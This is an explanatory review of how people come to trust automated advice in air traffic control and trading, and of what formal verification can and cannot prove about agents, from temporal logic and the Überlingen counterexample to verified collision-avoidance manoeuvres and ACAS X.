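Inconsistency in the controllers' own choices may be part of the explanation. Each participant saw the same conflict four times, and ten of the 14 solved it the same way every time by at least one of four measures. Westin's thesis, which combines these results with the Shannon data, concludes that controllers were consistent about the broad plan, such as whether one aircraft should pass behind the other, but varied in details such as whether to turn left or right. A replayed solution could therefore match a controller's usual plan but include a turn that the controller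 would not choose that day.

Another possible explanation was distrust of machines. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from either a human controller or automation. They accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so acceptance could barely differ between the two sources. They still rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer, though the solutions were the same. Some controllers reported accepting advice they disagreed with, so the high acceptance rate overstates their agreement.

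In a test of whether a clearer display would also help, nine trainees found one display much better for understanding the reasoning behind a solution, but they accepted 72.2% of advice with either display. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that familiar advice is more likely to be accepted comes mainly from the Shannon controllers, who had an average of only two and a half years' experience. They worked in a simulator that ran at four times real speed and did not let them change an aircraft's altitude. They always solved the conflicts by hand before receiving advice, so practice may have affected the results.

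Even if controllers do trust a tool more when it resembles them, designers should be careful with this effect. Westin warns that resemblance can raise trust regardless of how reliable the tool is. A tool that imitated a controller perfectly would repeat the controller's mistakes, and the controller would be less likely to notice them. Westin and colleagues suggest that a new aid could imitate its user at first and then gradually move towards better solutions. That might reduce disuse, but controllers would have formed their trust in the aid before its behaviour changed.

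### Traders and algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

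Westin and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and report that people often trust a machine more than a human adviser at first, but forgive its errors less. However, *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) found that some lay people assume that no system can perform as well as a human.

Aversion to algorithms may not extend to investing. In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023), participants chose between a human fund manager and an algorithm. They cared about returns and showed no aversion to the algorithm, even after it made mistakes. However, they could not tell skill from luck.

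That confusion makes calibration particularly hard in trading. Suppose a sound algorithm makes money on 55% of days, and each day's result is independent of the last. In a year of 250 trading days, its owner should expect two or three losing runs of at least five days. An owner who switches the algorithm off after five losing days in a row will probably abandon it within months, while a worthless algorithm with a lucky start could keep its owner's trust. A controller gets quicker feedback, because the radar soon shows whether a turn has kept two aircraft apart.

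Professional traders are sceptical of the newest agents. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, Risk.net, 20 November 2026), traders said they expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep human traders in work for some time. They have an interest in that conclusion, but calling their caution algorithm aversion would require evidence that the agents trade better than they do.

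Some amateurs are much less cautious. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding agent to build a system that trades on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The system runs around the clock without supervision, although its maker finds it frightening how easy it was to build. This is one person's story and isn't about trading shares, but it shows that professionals' caution does not limit what others will delegate to a machine.

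Traders also have to deal with agents that belong to strangers and rivals. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) distinguishes trust in an individual agent from trust in rules that force agents to behave reliably. A trader who buys through an order book usually does not know the seller, but can rely on the exchange to match orders by price and then by time. This reliance is closer to a controller's trust in an institution than in a colleague. It is limited because the matching rules do not stop many agents from selling at once.

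The evidence on trust is weaker in finance than in air traffic control. Researchers have watched air traffic controllers at work and run experiments with professionals, whereas the investing experiment used people acting as investors and the Risk.net article reports traders' opinions. Figures on how many banks use AI are a poor substitute for direct evidence of trust. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking such claims "with a pinch of salt" because the industry lacks a clear definition of adoption and a good way to measure the return. A firm could learn more from records of when its traders overrule an algorithm and what happens next, but it has little reason to share them with competitors.

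### Winikoff's three prerequisites, applied to SMART

In 2017 Winikoff proposed three prerequisites for trusting an autonomous system, which *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists as recourse, explanation, and verification and validation. Recourse is a way to get compensation or another remedy after the system causes harm, which lets people rely on an imperfect system. Explanation means the system can give reasons for a decision that went against someone. Verification and validation provide assurance that the system has the properties that matter most.

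In The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust*, which also asks designers to consider human values, Winikoff calls his three prerequisites for trust "educated guesses" because nobody had done the experiments. Researchers have since begun to run them. For instance, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) gave people explanations of an agent's behaviour and asked how far they trusted it. Such ratings can show whether an explanation raises trust, but they must be compared with the agent's actual reliability to show whether the increase is justified.

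Pilots follow an instruction to climb from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, without hearing a reason, because they have only seconds to act. Their training explains beforehand how TCAS works and why they should obey it, so an explanation may not have to come with each decision.

The FAA's planning tool SMART, which recommends changes to schedules and routes, leaves more time for explanations. Winikoff gives the example of software that sends rescuers to a disaster, where an assignment may look odd to one rescuer but still be right for the whole operation. Similarly, SMART might recommend delaying a flight from a quiet airport because of congestion elsewhere. The local manager could judge the advice better if the tool showed where the bottleneck was, how certain the forecast was, and what would probably happen if the flight left on time.

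Such an explanation may be hard to produce because SMART combines data on weather, traffic and staffing. Winikoff (2024) argues in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* that most research explains single components, and that explaining a system with several components is still hard.

Managers can decline SMART's recommendations, which may prevent harm but is not recourse in Winikoff's sense. If a manager accepts a bad recommendation, having been able to decline it does not help an airline that has lost money or a controller who now has too many aircraft.

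The controllers' union had no part in designing or testing SMART and said it therefore could not comment on the tool's effect on the workforce, according to the American broadcaster NPR. The union cannot vouch for the tool, though the FAA may still have tested it, possibly with help from individual controllers. Had the union been involved, it could have helped validate SMART by saying what controllers needed, and it could have told its members what the tests covered.

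Dave Riley, a retired controller, was less worried. He called SMART "another tool in the toolbox" and played down fears that it would go rogue, because people would still keep aircraft apart. His confidence depends on the tool's limited role rather than on evidence about its software, so it would not carry over to an agent that controlled a sector.

### Whether proofs change users' trust

A proof is meant to give good grounds for trusting a tool, but the tool's users may never see the proof. According to *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …* (2017), a survey of ways to help people trust machines appropriately, users often cannot relate to the evidence that formal methods produce. The controllers Procter and Rouncefield studied relied on experience, colleagues, cross-checks and training. They would not be able to judge directly from a theorem about the conflict detection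 tool whether to believe the tool about the two aircraft in front of them.

None of the experiments described here compared users who knew of a proof with users who did not. The nearest evidence comes from Westin and his colleagues, who told the Shannon controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. A proof of safety would support a similar promise. The Shannon controllers still rejected 34% of the advice, while the experienced Swedish controllers, who received the same assurance, accepted 95%. No comparison group went without the assurance, so its effect on acceptance is unknown. The Shannon rejections do show that controllers want more from a solution than safe separation, since they had been told that the solutions were safe.

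Proofs could affect trust indirectly, by persuading the experts who approve an agent. Controllers already trust colleagues they have never met because they trust the process that qualified them, and they might similarly trust an agent that had passed a demanding approval process.

A proof could also encourage misuse. A trader who hears that engineers have "proved" an algorithm safe may not realise that the proof shows only that it stays within its position limit. The algorithm could still lose a great deal of money on the shares it is allowed to hold.

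Training could reduce that danger by teaching users what a proof assumes. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* recommends that verification and validation include training with realistic scenarios and information that helps users understand a system's goals and limitations. For example, engineers could prove that the storm-avoidance tool described earlier would return an aircraft safely to its route only if the aircraft was within 15 miles of it. Controllers who had practised with the tool on both sides of that limit would know to check its advice for an aircraft 25 miles off its route.

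## What does formal verification prove about agents, and what does it leave out?

An agent can fail even when a proof about it is correct, because the engineers left something important out of their model or specified the wrong behavior.

### States, transitions and time

A state is everything the model records at one moment, and a transition is a step from one state to the next. In a model of a trading algorithm, a state might record how many shares the firm holds and which of its orders are waiting in the order book. When one of those orders trades, the model moves to a state with a different number of shares. A run is any sequence of states that the transitions allow.

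Engineers describe what should be true of these runs in temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. The two most common are "always", with the symbol □, and "eventually", with the symbol ◇:

□ (holding ≤ 50,000)

□ (order sent → ◇ order filled or cancelled)

The first formula means that the firm holds at most 50,000 shares in every state of every run. The second means that whenever the firm sends an order, eventually either the order trades or the firm cancels it.

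A model checker begins at the starting state and finds every state the system can reach in one step, then every new state it can reach in two, and so on. It keeps a list so that it never examines the same state twice. If it finds a state that breaks an "always" property, it prints the run that led there, which engineers call a counterexample. If it runs out of new states first, the property holds in every run of the model, however long.

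Checking "eventually" requires a different search, because an order that has waited for an hour might still trade in the next minute. To refute the second formula, the model checker has to find either a dead end or a loop the system could repeat forever, in which the order stays in the book.

### Two aircraft and a controller

Suppose aircraft A and B are converging at the same height. Their crews must never both follow an instruction to climb or both follow an instruction to descend. Each state of a small model records what the collision avoidance system TCAS has chosen (nothing yet, A up and B down, or A down and B up) and which instruction each crew is following. At the start, TCAS has chosen nothing and both aircraft are level.

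In the first version of the model, TCAS makes its choice and the crews then obey, in either order. In the second version, a controller may also tell A's crew to climb or descend at any time, and the crew may follow the controller instead of TCAS. The search finds these new states at each step:

| Steps from the start | Crews obey TCAS | Controller may overrule TCAS for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
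| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4, of which 2 break the property |
| Total | 9 | 15 |

The property holds in all nine states of the first version. In the second, the model checker reports a counterexample three steps long:

1. The controller tells A to descend, and A's crew begins to do so.
2. TCAS tells A to climb and B to descend.
3. B's crew obeys TCAS while A's crew continues to follow the controller, so both aircraft descend.

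This is what happened at Überlingen. No shorter counterexample exists, since the search had already covered everything within two steps.

The engineers might now add the rule that ICAO made clear after the accident, that a crew with a TCAS instruction follows it and ignores the controller. The property still fails. If the controller had A descending before TCAS acted, and B's crew reacts first, both aircraft descend until A's crew changes over. A second of overlap may be harmless, so the engineers could ask for less:

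□ (both descending → ◇ not both descending)

A matching formula would cover climbing. The new property holds as long as every crew eventually obeys, but it sets no deadline, so it would also hold if A's crew obeyed a minute too late. A useful version needs a clock, as well as the heights and speeds that determine how much delay is safe. Each of these makes the model much larger.

### Proofs for any number of agents

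A model checker can cover far more orderings than a tester because many of them lead to the same state. Three agents that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 5.55 trillion orders. But at any moment each agent has completed between 0 and 10 steps, so there are only 11³, or 1,331, combinations of completed steps. Shared data, such as a firm's holding, adds more states, but the total is usually manageable.

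But twenty such agents have 11²⁰ combinations, about 670 billion billion, which is too many for any computer to list. A search with three agents also can't prove how a system with four will behave.

Theorem proving avoids both problems by reasoning about steps instead of listing states. Take the two copies of a trading algorithm that broke a shared limit of 50,000 shares because each could read the firm's holding before the other bought. Suppose each copy must now reserve shares before buying them, and it checks the limit and makes the reservation in one indivisible step. With H for the shares held and R for the shares reserved, the claim to prove is

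H + R ≤ 50,000

- The claim is true at the start, when H is 40,000 and R is 0.
- A copy may reserve n shares only if H + R + n ≤ 50,000, so the claim is still true afterwards.
- Buying the reserved shares raises H by n and lowers R by n, so the sum stays the same.
- Selling shares or dropping a reservation lowers the sum.

These are the only steps that any copy can take, so the claim always holds. The argument doesn't depend on the number of copies, so it covers 2,000 as well as two. Winikoff mentions a similar proof by Mermet and colleagues about a robot on a grid, which holds for a grid of any size.

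An invariant is a claim that every step preserves, and finding one usually takes skill. The obvious claim, H ≤ 50,000, is true here, but the same argument can't prove it, because a state with 50,000 shares held and 10,000 reserved satisfies the claim and the next purchase would break it. The system never reaches that state, but the proof has to rule it out, which is why the invariant includes R. When a proof attempt fails, the engineer may not know whether the system is wrong or the invariant is too weak, whereas a model checker would have supplied a counterexample.

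*Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) models trust between agents in Event-B, a language for building models in stages. A software tool generates a separate check for each kind of step and each invariant. In the model, one agent trusts another with a task only if it can verify that the other is able and committed to do it, so a delivery vehicle with an excellent record but a low battery would not qualify. The first stage covers ability, the second adds what the trusting agent knows, and the third adds commitment. The tool proved automatically that no agent ever trusts itself, because the model allows a new trust relation only between different agents. Such proofs show that the model's records stay consistent, but not that the battery reading was right.

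### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between a designer's model of the environment and the real world the "reality gap", and considers it arguably the biggest challenge from outside the system. An engineer can describe an agent's program exactly, but not the weather, the other pilots or the rest of the market.

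Fisher and colleagues respond by verifying something smaller. They check that the agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe, and they leave the effects of its choices to other methods. Dennis and colleagues show the change in symbols. The usual safety property is □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Theirs is

□ B ¬bad

where B stands for "the agent believes". In every state, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. A further rule covers its intentions: if the agent believes that a goal would eventually lead to something bad, it never adopts that goal.

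This works best when a separate agent makes the decisions and an ordinary control system carries them out. An autopilot handles continuous quantities such as speed and bank angle. The agent receives simple reports from it, such as whether another aircraft is approaching, and chooses from a limited number of plans. The model checker tries every combination of reports, even implausible ones. Ten yes-or-no reports give 1,024 combinations at each decision. The researchers' tool explores the agent's actual program, so nobody has to write a separate model that might differ from it. Dennis and colleagues note that this is typically much slower than checking a model.

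Fisher and colleagues translated part of the British Rules of the Air into formulas for an unmanned aircraft. One rule requires two aircraft that meet head-on to turn right. They verified that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes its own direction is to the right. This property would still hold if the sensor missed the other aircraft or the rudder had jammed.

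Engineers can add facts about the world as explicit assumptions. In a simulated rescue, the researchers proved that a search robot leaves an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If its sensors are accurate, the robot leaves only if it has found a survivor or the area really is empty. Engineers can also verify several agents one at a time and then combine the results by proof, assuming that messages between the agents arrive.

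Formal verification could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, since a broken fuel line might push it off. It could prove that if the satellite believes it has left the path, it will eventually intend to return. One attempted proof failed and exposed a real bug, in which a badly timed message made the satellite try to go to two places at once.

Fisher and colleagues defend the approach by comparing agents with people. Aviation regulators assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely examine that assumption. Engineers can check whether a software agent with the right information will try to do the same.

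The comparison also shows the method's weakness, which is that it doesn't check whether the agent's beliefs are true. Before the Washington collision, the helicopter's crew probably thought they were 100 feet lower than they were. A software agent with the same faulty reading could have satisfied □ B ¬bad until impact. Fisher and colleagues accept this and call for a second analysis of how accurate the agent's beliefs are. That analysis is much easier for an altimeter reading than for a trading algorithm's beliefs about its competitors.

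### What an agent can know

Winikoff describes work by Lomuscio and colleagues that adds a knowledge operator, usually written K, to temporal logic. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every state the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Unlike a belief, knowledge in these logics cannot be false.

The operator would have been useful before Überlingen. The controller's screen did not show TCAS instructions, so a state in which TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb looked the same to him as one in which it had not. An engineer could have asked a model checker about

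□ (TCAS tells A to climb → K_controller (TCAS tells A to climb))

The formula fails as soon as TCAS issues an instruction. If designers add that instruction to the controller's screen, the formula holds in the model, but a real controller busy at a second workstation may still not see it.

What an agent knows also limits what a specification can reasonably require of it. If the order book looks the same whether or not competitors are about to sell, a trading algorithm can't tell the two cases apart. It therefore can't reliably meet a specification that requires it to hold its shares in one case and sell them in the other.

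Another extension, alternating-time temporal logic, describes what groups of agents can achieve together. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) identifies it as the dominant specification language in tools for verifying multi-agent systems. In the second version of the two-aircraft model, the crews can keep their aircraft apart whatever the controller does, because both can obey TCAS. Ordinary temporal logic shows only that some runs break the property, but alternating-time temporal logic also shows that the crews could have prevented those runs, which suggests training as a remedy.

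### Specifications that ask for too little or too much

Winikoff argues that simple specifications often fail to express what people need from an agent. Requiring that something "eventually" happen is too weak, because an algorithm that must eventually sell a block of shares could take a year and still meet its specification. He suggests that this rarely matters for a printer queue, because the jobs finish promptly unless the system gets stuck. An agent that plans a factory's work, however, may never get stuck and still take far too long.

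"Always succeeds" is too strong. No algorithm can sell shares if nobody will buy them, and no robot can clean a room behind a locked door. An engineer who tries to prove such a property will fail, however good the agent is. Winikoff proposes asking for success only where success is possible:

(I ∧ ∃A [A]G) → [P]G

Here I is the assumed starting conditions, G is the goal, P is the agent's program, and [A]G means that G must be true after the sequence of actions A. If some sequence of actions would achieve the goal, the program must achieve it.

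He points out that even this formula is not quite right. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one. A winning action exists, so the formula requires the agent to win, but the agent cannot know which door to open. A correct formula would have to include what the agent can know. He suggests replacing "eventually" with "reasonably soon" by requiring the agent to finish within some multiple of the best possible time, which means working out that time for every starting position. Both corrections make the formula longer, and he expects them to make it harder to verify.

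Proofs can also rest on unstated assumptions. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle and discarding half of what remains. Programmers relied on a proof of it for years, until a user reported a bug in the version in a standard Java library. The program found the middle by adding the two end positions and dividing by two. In a list with more than about a billion entries, that sum can exceed the largest number the variable can hold, so the result is wrong. The proof assumed that numbers could grow without limit, which was harmless when no computer had enough memory for such a list.

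### The cleaning robot

Winikoff demonstrated the danger with his simulated cleaning robot, which moves around a grid, picks up rubbish and takes it to a bin. The robot records how much rubbish it believes each square contains and marks squares it has not examined as unknown.

His informal proof used a number, M, for the work left to do. M is the rubbish that the robot believes is on the grid plus half of what it is carrying, and each unknown square counts as slightly more than the most rubbish a square can hold. If the robot picks up two units, the total for the grid falls by two and half the load rises by one, so M falls by one. Dropping the load in a bin and examining an unknown square also lower M. Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot always does something else after a move. So M must reach zero, at which point the robot has finished.

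He then ran the program from every possible start on a grid of two squares by two, with at most three units of rubbish on a square and a few similar limits. This took just under 44 minutes for 35,840,000 starting states. Some runs went wrong:

- The robot stopped although rubbish remained.
- It tried forever to pick up rubbish that was not there.
- It got stuck in a state that none of its rules covered.
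- It recovered from an error by luck. The program stored "unknown" as −1. If the robot believed that a square held one unit and picked up two, its record fell to −1, so it examined the square again.

In a separate experiment with no bins on the grid, the robot also failed once it had picked something up.

The proof relied on the assumptions that the grid has at least one bin and that the robot's initial beliefs are true. Once he imposed both conditions, exhaustive runs of a matching model found no errors. The proof therefore supported a narrower claim than he had stated.

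The first failure is the most worrying because a robot that stopped too early had still met its specification. Its formal goal was to believe that every square was clean. A proof in the style of Fisher, Dennis and Webster would also miss this kind of failure unless somebody separately checked that the agent's beliefs were true.

Random tests took less effort. One hundred tests found the first two kinds of error, and 1,000 found all four in less than half a second. The example covers one simple robot and an informal proof, so it is weak evidence of how often proofs in general go wrong. A computer-checked proof would probably have exposed the missing bins, since it would have required evidence that a bin exists before the robot could travel to one.

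Random tests were much less suited to finding how long the robot can take. Across 57,344 correct starts on the same small grid, the basic robot travelled 6.18 squares on average. The worst case was 26 squares, and only four starts led to it. If every start were equally likely, 1,000 random tests would have about a 7% chance of including at least one of those four.

### How many accidents such proofs could prevent

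To support his case, Winikoff cites Donald MacKenzie, a historian and sociologist of technology, who counted about 1,100 accidental deaths up to 1992 in which computers played a part. Over 90% involved faulty interaction between people and computers, often because of poor interface design or organisational failings. Physical faults such as electromagnetic interference accounted for another 4%. Software faults caused no more than 3%, about 30 deaths.

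These figures are more than three decades old, and in 2010 Winikoff knew of no newer analysis. They are also sensitive to single events, since 28 of the 30 deaths attributed to software came from one failed interception by a faulty Patriot missile system during the 1991 Gulf War. Few programs of that period chose their own actions, and a count of deaths leaves out financial losses like Knight Capital's.

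Still, given the count, checking code against its specification probably would not have prevented most computer-related deaths of the period. The count is weaker evidence about formal methods as a whole, because engineers can model people too. Winikoff cites work by Rushby and colleagues, who modelled a cockpit system and its pilots' beliefs about it, then used a model checker to find situations where the two differed.

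### Combining proofs with tests

Winikoff proposes linking proofs and tests through intermediate steps that change one thing at a time, so that any difference in the results has a clear cause:

| Comparison | What a difference suggests | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests and every small case, both on the program | Too few tests, or cases that are too small | 100 tests were too few and 1,000 were enough |
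| Every small case, on the program and on the model | The model does not match the program | The program confused −1 with "unknown" |
| Every small case and the proof, both on the model | A hidden assumption, or cases that are too small | Two missing assumptions |

Even simple test environments can be effective. Luckcuck cites a study in which a robot's field trial revealed 33 bugs, and researchers could reproduce all but one in a crude simulation. Winikoff nevertheless calls his own method tentative.

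The other remedy is to write the assumptions down and check them while the system runs. TCAS version 7.1 does this when it checks whether each aircraft is responding as instructed. A trading firm could check that its price data is less than a second old. It could not easily monitor the assumption that its competitors will not all sell at once, because the first sign that it was false might be a crash.

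### Agents that learn or run on language models

Formal verification methods so far suit agents with explicit rules. Luckcuck recommends using such agents for high-level decisions and using neural networks only for tasks that are hard to describe in rules, such as recognising objects.

Engineers can verify some properties of a trained network, typically that every input within a certain range leads to an acceptable output. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues that this kind of verification is poorly suited to two kinds of learning agent. An agent with memory responds to its whole history, so a proof has to cover every history it might encounter. When several agents learn together, each one's actions change what the others observe, and they may jointly cause a failure.

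One way round the problem is to replace the network with something simpler. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes training decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) to imitate a group of networks of the kind that might control a drone swarm. The trees matched the networks 97.9% of the time. A model checker that calculates probabilities then analysed the trees in pairs. Adding the risks for all the pairs, of which there are 190 in a group of 20 drones, gives an upper limit on the group's risk.

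However, the proof applies to the trees, and the drones would run the networks. If an agent made 100 decisions, each with an independent 2.1% chance of differing from the tree's, at least one would differ in 88% of runs. Many of these differences would be harmless, so the researchers sampled the original networks' behaviour and found that the safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. That is encouraging for a research system, but this kind of sampling can't confirm that a system meets aviation requirements as strict as one failure in a billion hours.

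Researchers have had more success verifying the rules by which language-model agents cooperate than verifying the agents themselves. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write protocols for groups of three to seven agents, specifying which messages each agent may send and which agents may use a shared resource. A model checker searched the protocols for faults, chiefly deadlocks, in which every agent waits for another. The language model used each counterexample to repair the protocol. In one common fault, a coordinating agent finished after receiving the expected number of messages, but another agent, whose tool had failed, sent an extra message that would never be read.

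All 48 protocols eventually passed verification, 30 on the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs. The largest had 7.7 million states, and every final check took less than a minute. Agents then attempted 15 of the tasks, using both verified protocols and versions that had not passed. They got stuck in 14.1% of runs with the verified protocols and 31.1% of runs with the others.

A verified protocol can still deadlock in use because the agents don't have to follow it exactly. They receive the verified steps as written instructions, and a language model may carry them out in a different order. Xia and colleagues used a run-time monitor that blocked messages the protocol never allows, but it did not enforce the order of the allowed ones. They also left out "eventually" properties, which state that something must eventually happen, because an agent that reviews drafts may legitimately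 keep rejecting them. Their tasks came from fields such as software development and manufacturing, where the agents cooperate, whereas trading firms compete.

Other researchers check individual actions as the agents run. The negotiation system in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* checks messages against fixed conditions, without complete coverage, so that it can keep pace with live agents. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that in every test, its system, Agent-C, kept agents to their rules about the order of actions. The developers ran these evaluations themselves, and agents that follow every rule can still act badly if the rules are flawed.

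Agent-C's developers say that language models can also write those rules from ordinary policy documents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Agent-C uses a different formal language, so both findings could be right. The review also gave seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating, because each of the seven depended on one or two narrow studies.

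A mistranslation can be hard to notice. Suppose a firm's policy is that no order may go out until a risk check has passed, and a language model translates it as

□ (order sent → ◇ risk check passed)

The formula would allow the algorithm to send the order an hour before passing the check. A model checker could still prove the formula, which is grammatical and mentions the right events.

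## What has been proved about collision avoidance and air traffic control?

The specification for collision avoidance is simply that two aircraft must never come closer than a stated distance. The model is harder to write because aircraft move continuously. A model checker can list the nine states of the small TCAS model, but not the infinitely many positions of two real aircraft.

Engineers therefore use hybrid systems, models that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Between decisions, differential equations describe how positions and speeds change. A decision switches the model to different equations. For example, if h′ is the rate of change of an aircraft's height h, the model might use h′ = 0 in level flight and h′ = 25 feet per second once the pilot has obeyed an instruction to climb. A proof has to cover whole regions of positions and every moment when a decision might come.

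### A game between two aircraft

*Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management* (Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry, 1998) examines how an aircraft can stay safe without knowing what another will do. At the time, the aviation industry was considering "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes. The paper models two aircraft at the same height, where aircraft 1 must stay at least 5 miles from aircraft 2. It treats aircraft 2 as an opponent that may choose any speed or rate of turn within known limits.

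The calculation works backwards from the 5-mile circle. A position is losing if aircraft 2 can bring the two aircraft within 5 miles of each other whatever aircraft 1 does. Suppose both fly in the same direction, aircraft 2 is 8 miles ahead, and they can change only their speeds. The minimum speed is 2 miles a minute for aircraft 1 and 1 mile a minute for aircraft 2. If both fly at their minimum speeds, the gap shrinks to 5 miles in three minutes and keeps shrinking, so the position is losing.

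Aircraft 1 may make any maneuver outside the losing region, for instance to save fuel. On the boundary, it must take the one action that keeps it out of the region. If only speeds can change, that means slowing down when the other aircraft is ahead and speeding up when the other aircraft is behind.

Tomlin and colleagues then analysed a manoeuvre in which both aircraft turn aside by 45 degrees, fly parallel to their original paths for a while, and turn back. The manoeuvre shrinks the unsafe region, because many positions that are unsafe if the aircraft fly straight on are safe if they turn. The proof assumes that both aircraft change heading instantly and simultaneously. It also covers only two aircraft, although the researchers proposed a roundabout for three.

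### Roundabouts that aircraft can fly

Platzer and Clarke (2009), in *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers*, verified a roundabout manoeuvre made of curves. Two aircraft that come too close agree on a centre, curve right to join a circle, follow it to the left, and leave in their original directions. The curves matter because no airliner can turn 45 degrees instantly, and a proof that assumes instant turns describes a path no aircraft can follow. Verification was needed because model checking had already shown that an older roundabout design could fail to prevent a collision unless the aircraft met at right angles.

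The circling phase shows how a proof can cover every moment without calculating where the aircraft are. Let x and y be their positions, c the centre and ω the rate at which both go round. An aircraft on a circle moves at right angles to the line from the centre. If ⊥ stands for a quarter turn, the two velocities are ω(x − c)⊥ and ω(y − c)⊥, and their difference is ω(x − y)⊥. The squared distance between the aircraft, D = |x − y|², therefore changes at the rate

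D′ = 2(x − y) · ω(x − y)⊥ = 0

The result is zero because rotating any line by 90 degrees puts it at right angles to its original direction. Aircraft that are far enough apart when they start circling stay that far apart, whatever the size of the circle, their speed or the required distance.

Entry and exit took more work to verify. Platzer and Clarke divided the proof into seven parts, which showed, for example, that the aircraft reach the circle within a limited time and that leaving it can't cause a new conflict. The theorem prover KeYmaera automated most of the proof, but people had to simplify the arithmetic and decide how to divide the proof.

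Tomlin and colleagues treat the other aircraft as an opponent, while Platzer and Clarke treat it as a partner that agrees on the circle and acts at the same time. Assuming an opponent is safer but requires aircraft to keep further apart. Platzer and Clarke's result does not cover a partner that leaves the circle early. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later proved similar controllers safe for any number of aircraft, even when a newcomer does not know that a manoeuvre is under way. Every aircraft still has to run the controller.

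### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Researchers designed those manoeuvres to be provably safe. The FAA designed ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, to perform well in realistic encounters, and the proofs came afterwards. The version for airliners advises pilots only to change or keep their rate of climb or descent. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

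Its advice comes from a table calculated in advance. Each entry describes one state of an encounter, including the distance between the aircraft, their closing speed, their rates of climb and the previous advice. The entry holds a score for each possible piece of advice. The designers set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. A program then calculates the scores by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the encounter so that each score accounts for the best advice that could follow.

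Suppose ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a near collision and 10 points to an alert. If the risk of a near collision is 1% without an alert and 0.1% with an instruction to climb, the expected penalty is 100 points for staying silent and 10 + 10 = 20 points for the instruction, so ACAS X tells the pilot to climb. If the risks are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties are 5 and 11 points, so ACAS X stays silent even though climbing would be slightly safer. The designers accept this because pilots would not tolerate constant alerts.

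In flight, the system blends the scores of the nearest entries. The table defines 29,212,664 regions between entries, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases.

### Where advice is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) first worked out, without using the table, the positions from which following each piece of advice would prevent a near collision. They could then check whether the table gave that advice only in those positions.

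Take the instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The pilot accelerates upwards at a or more until the aircraft reaches the target speed u, and then keeps climbing at least that fast. If the aircraft starts with vertical speed v, its height gain after t seconds is at least

h(t) = vt + at²/2, until t = (u − v)/a

h(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a), after that

The model sets the acceleration a to a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. An aircraft in level flight reaches 25 feet per second in about 3 seconds, and from then on it has gained at least 25t − 39 feet by time t. It may climb faster but not more slowly, so every possible path lies on or above this curve. The advice is safe if the other aircraft, called the intruder, is more than 100 feet below the curve whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally.

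If the intruder is flying level at the same height, the instruction has to come at least 5.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet, since 25 × 5.6 − 39 is just over 100. The theorem has this form, adapted from a later restatement in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026):

(safe start) → [(give safe advice or wait; pilot accelerates; aircraft move)*] no near collision

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means the steps may repeat any number of times. The theorem therefore covers encounters in which the advice changes repeatedly, provided each new piece of advice is safe when ACAS X gives it. A newer version of KeYmaera checked the proof. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that automatically derives a usable formula for the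 safe region.

Real pilots do not react at once. In a second model, the pilot may take some seconds to respond and may accelerate in either direction meanwhile, up to a limit. The assumed limit makes a large difference to the example:

| What the pilot does before obeying | Warning needed |
|---|---|
| Obeys at once | 5.6 seconds |
| Flies level for 5 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Accelerates downwards at half of gravity for 5 seconds | About 45 seconds |

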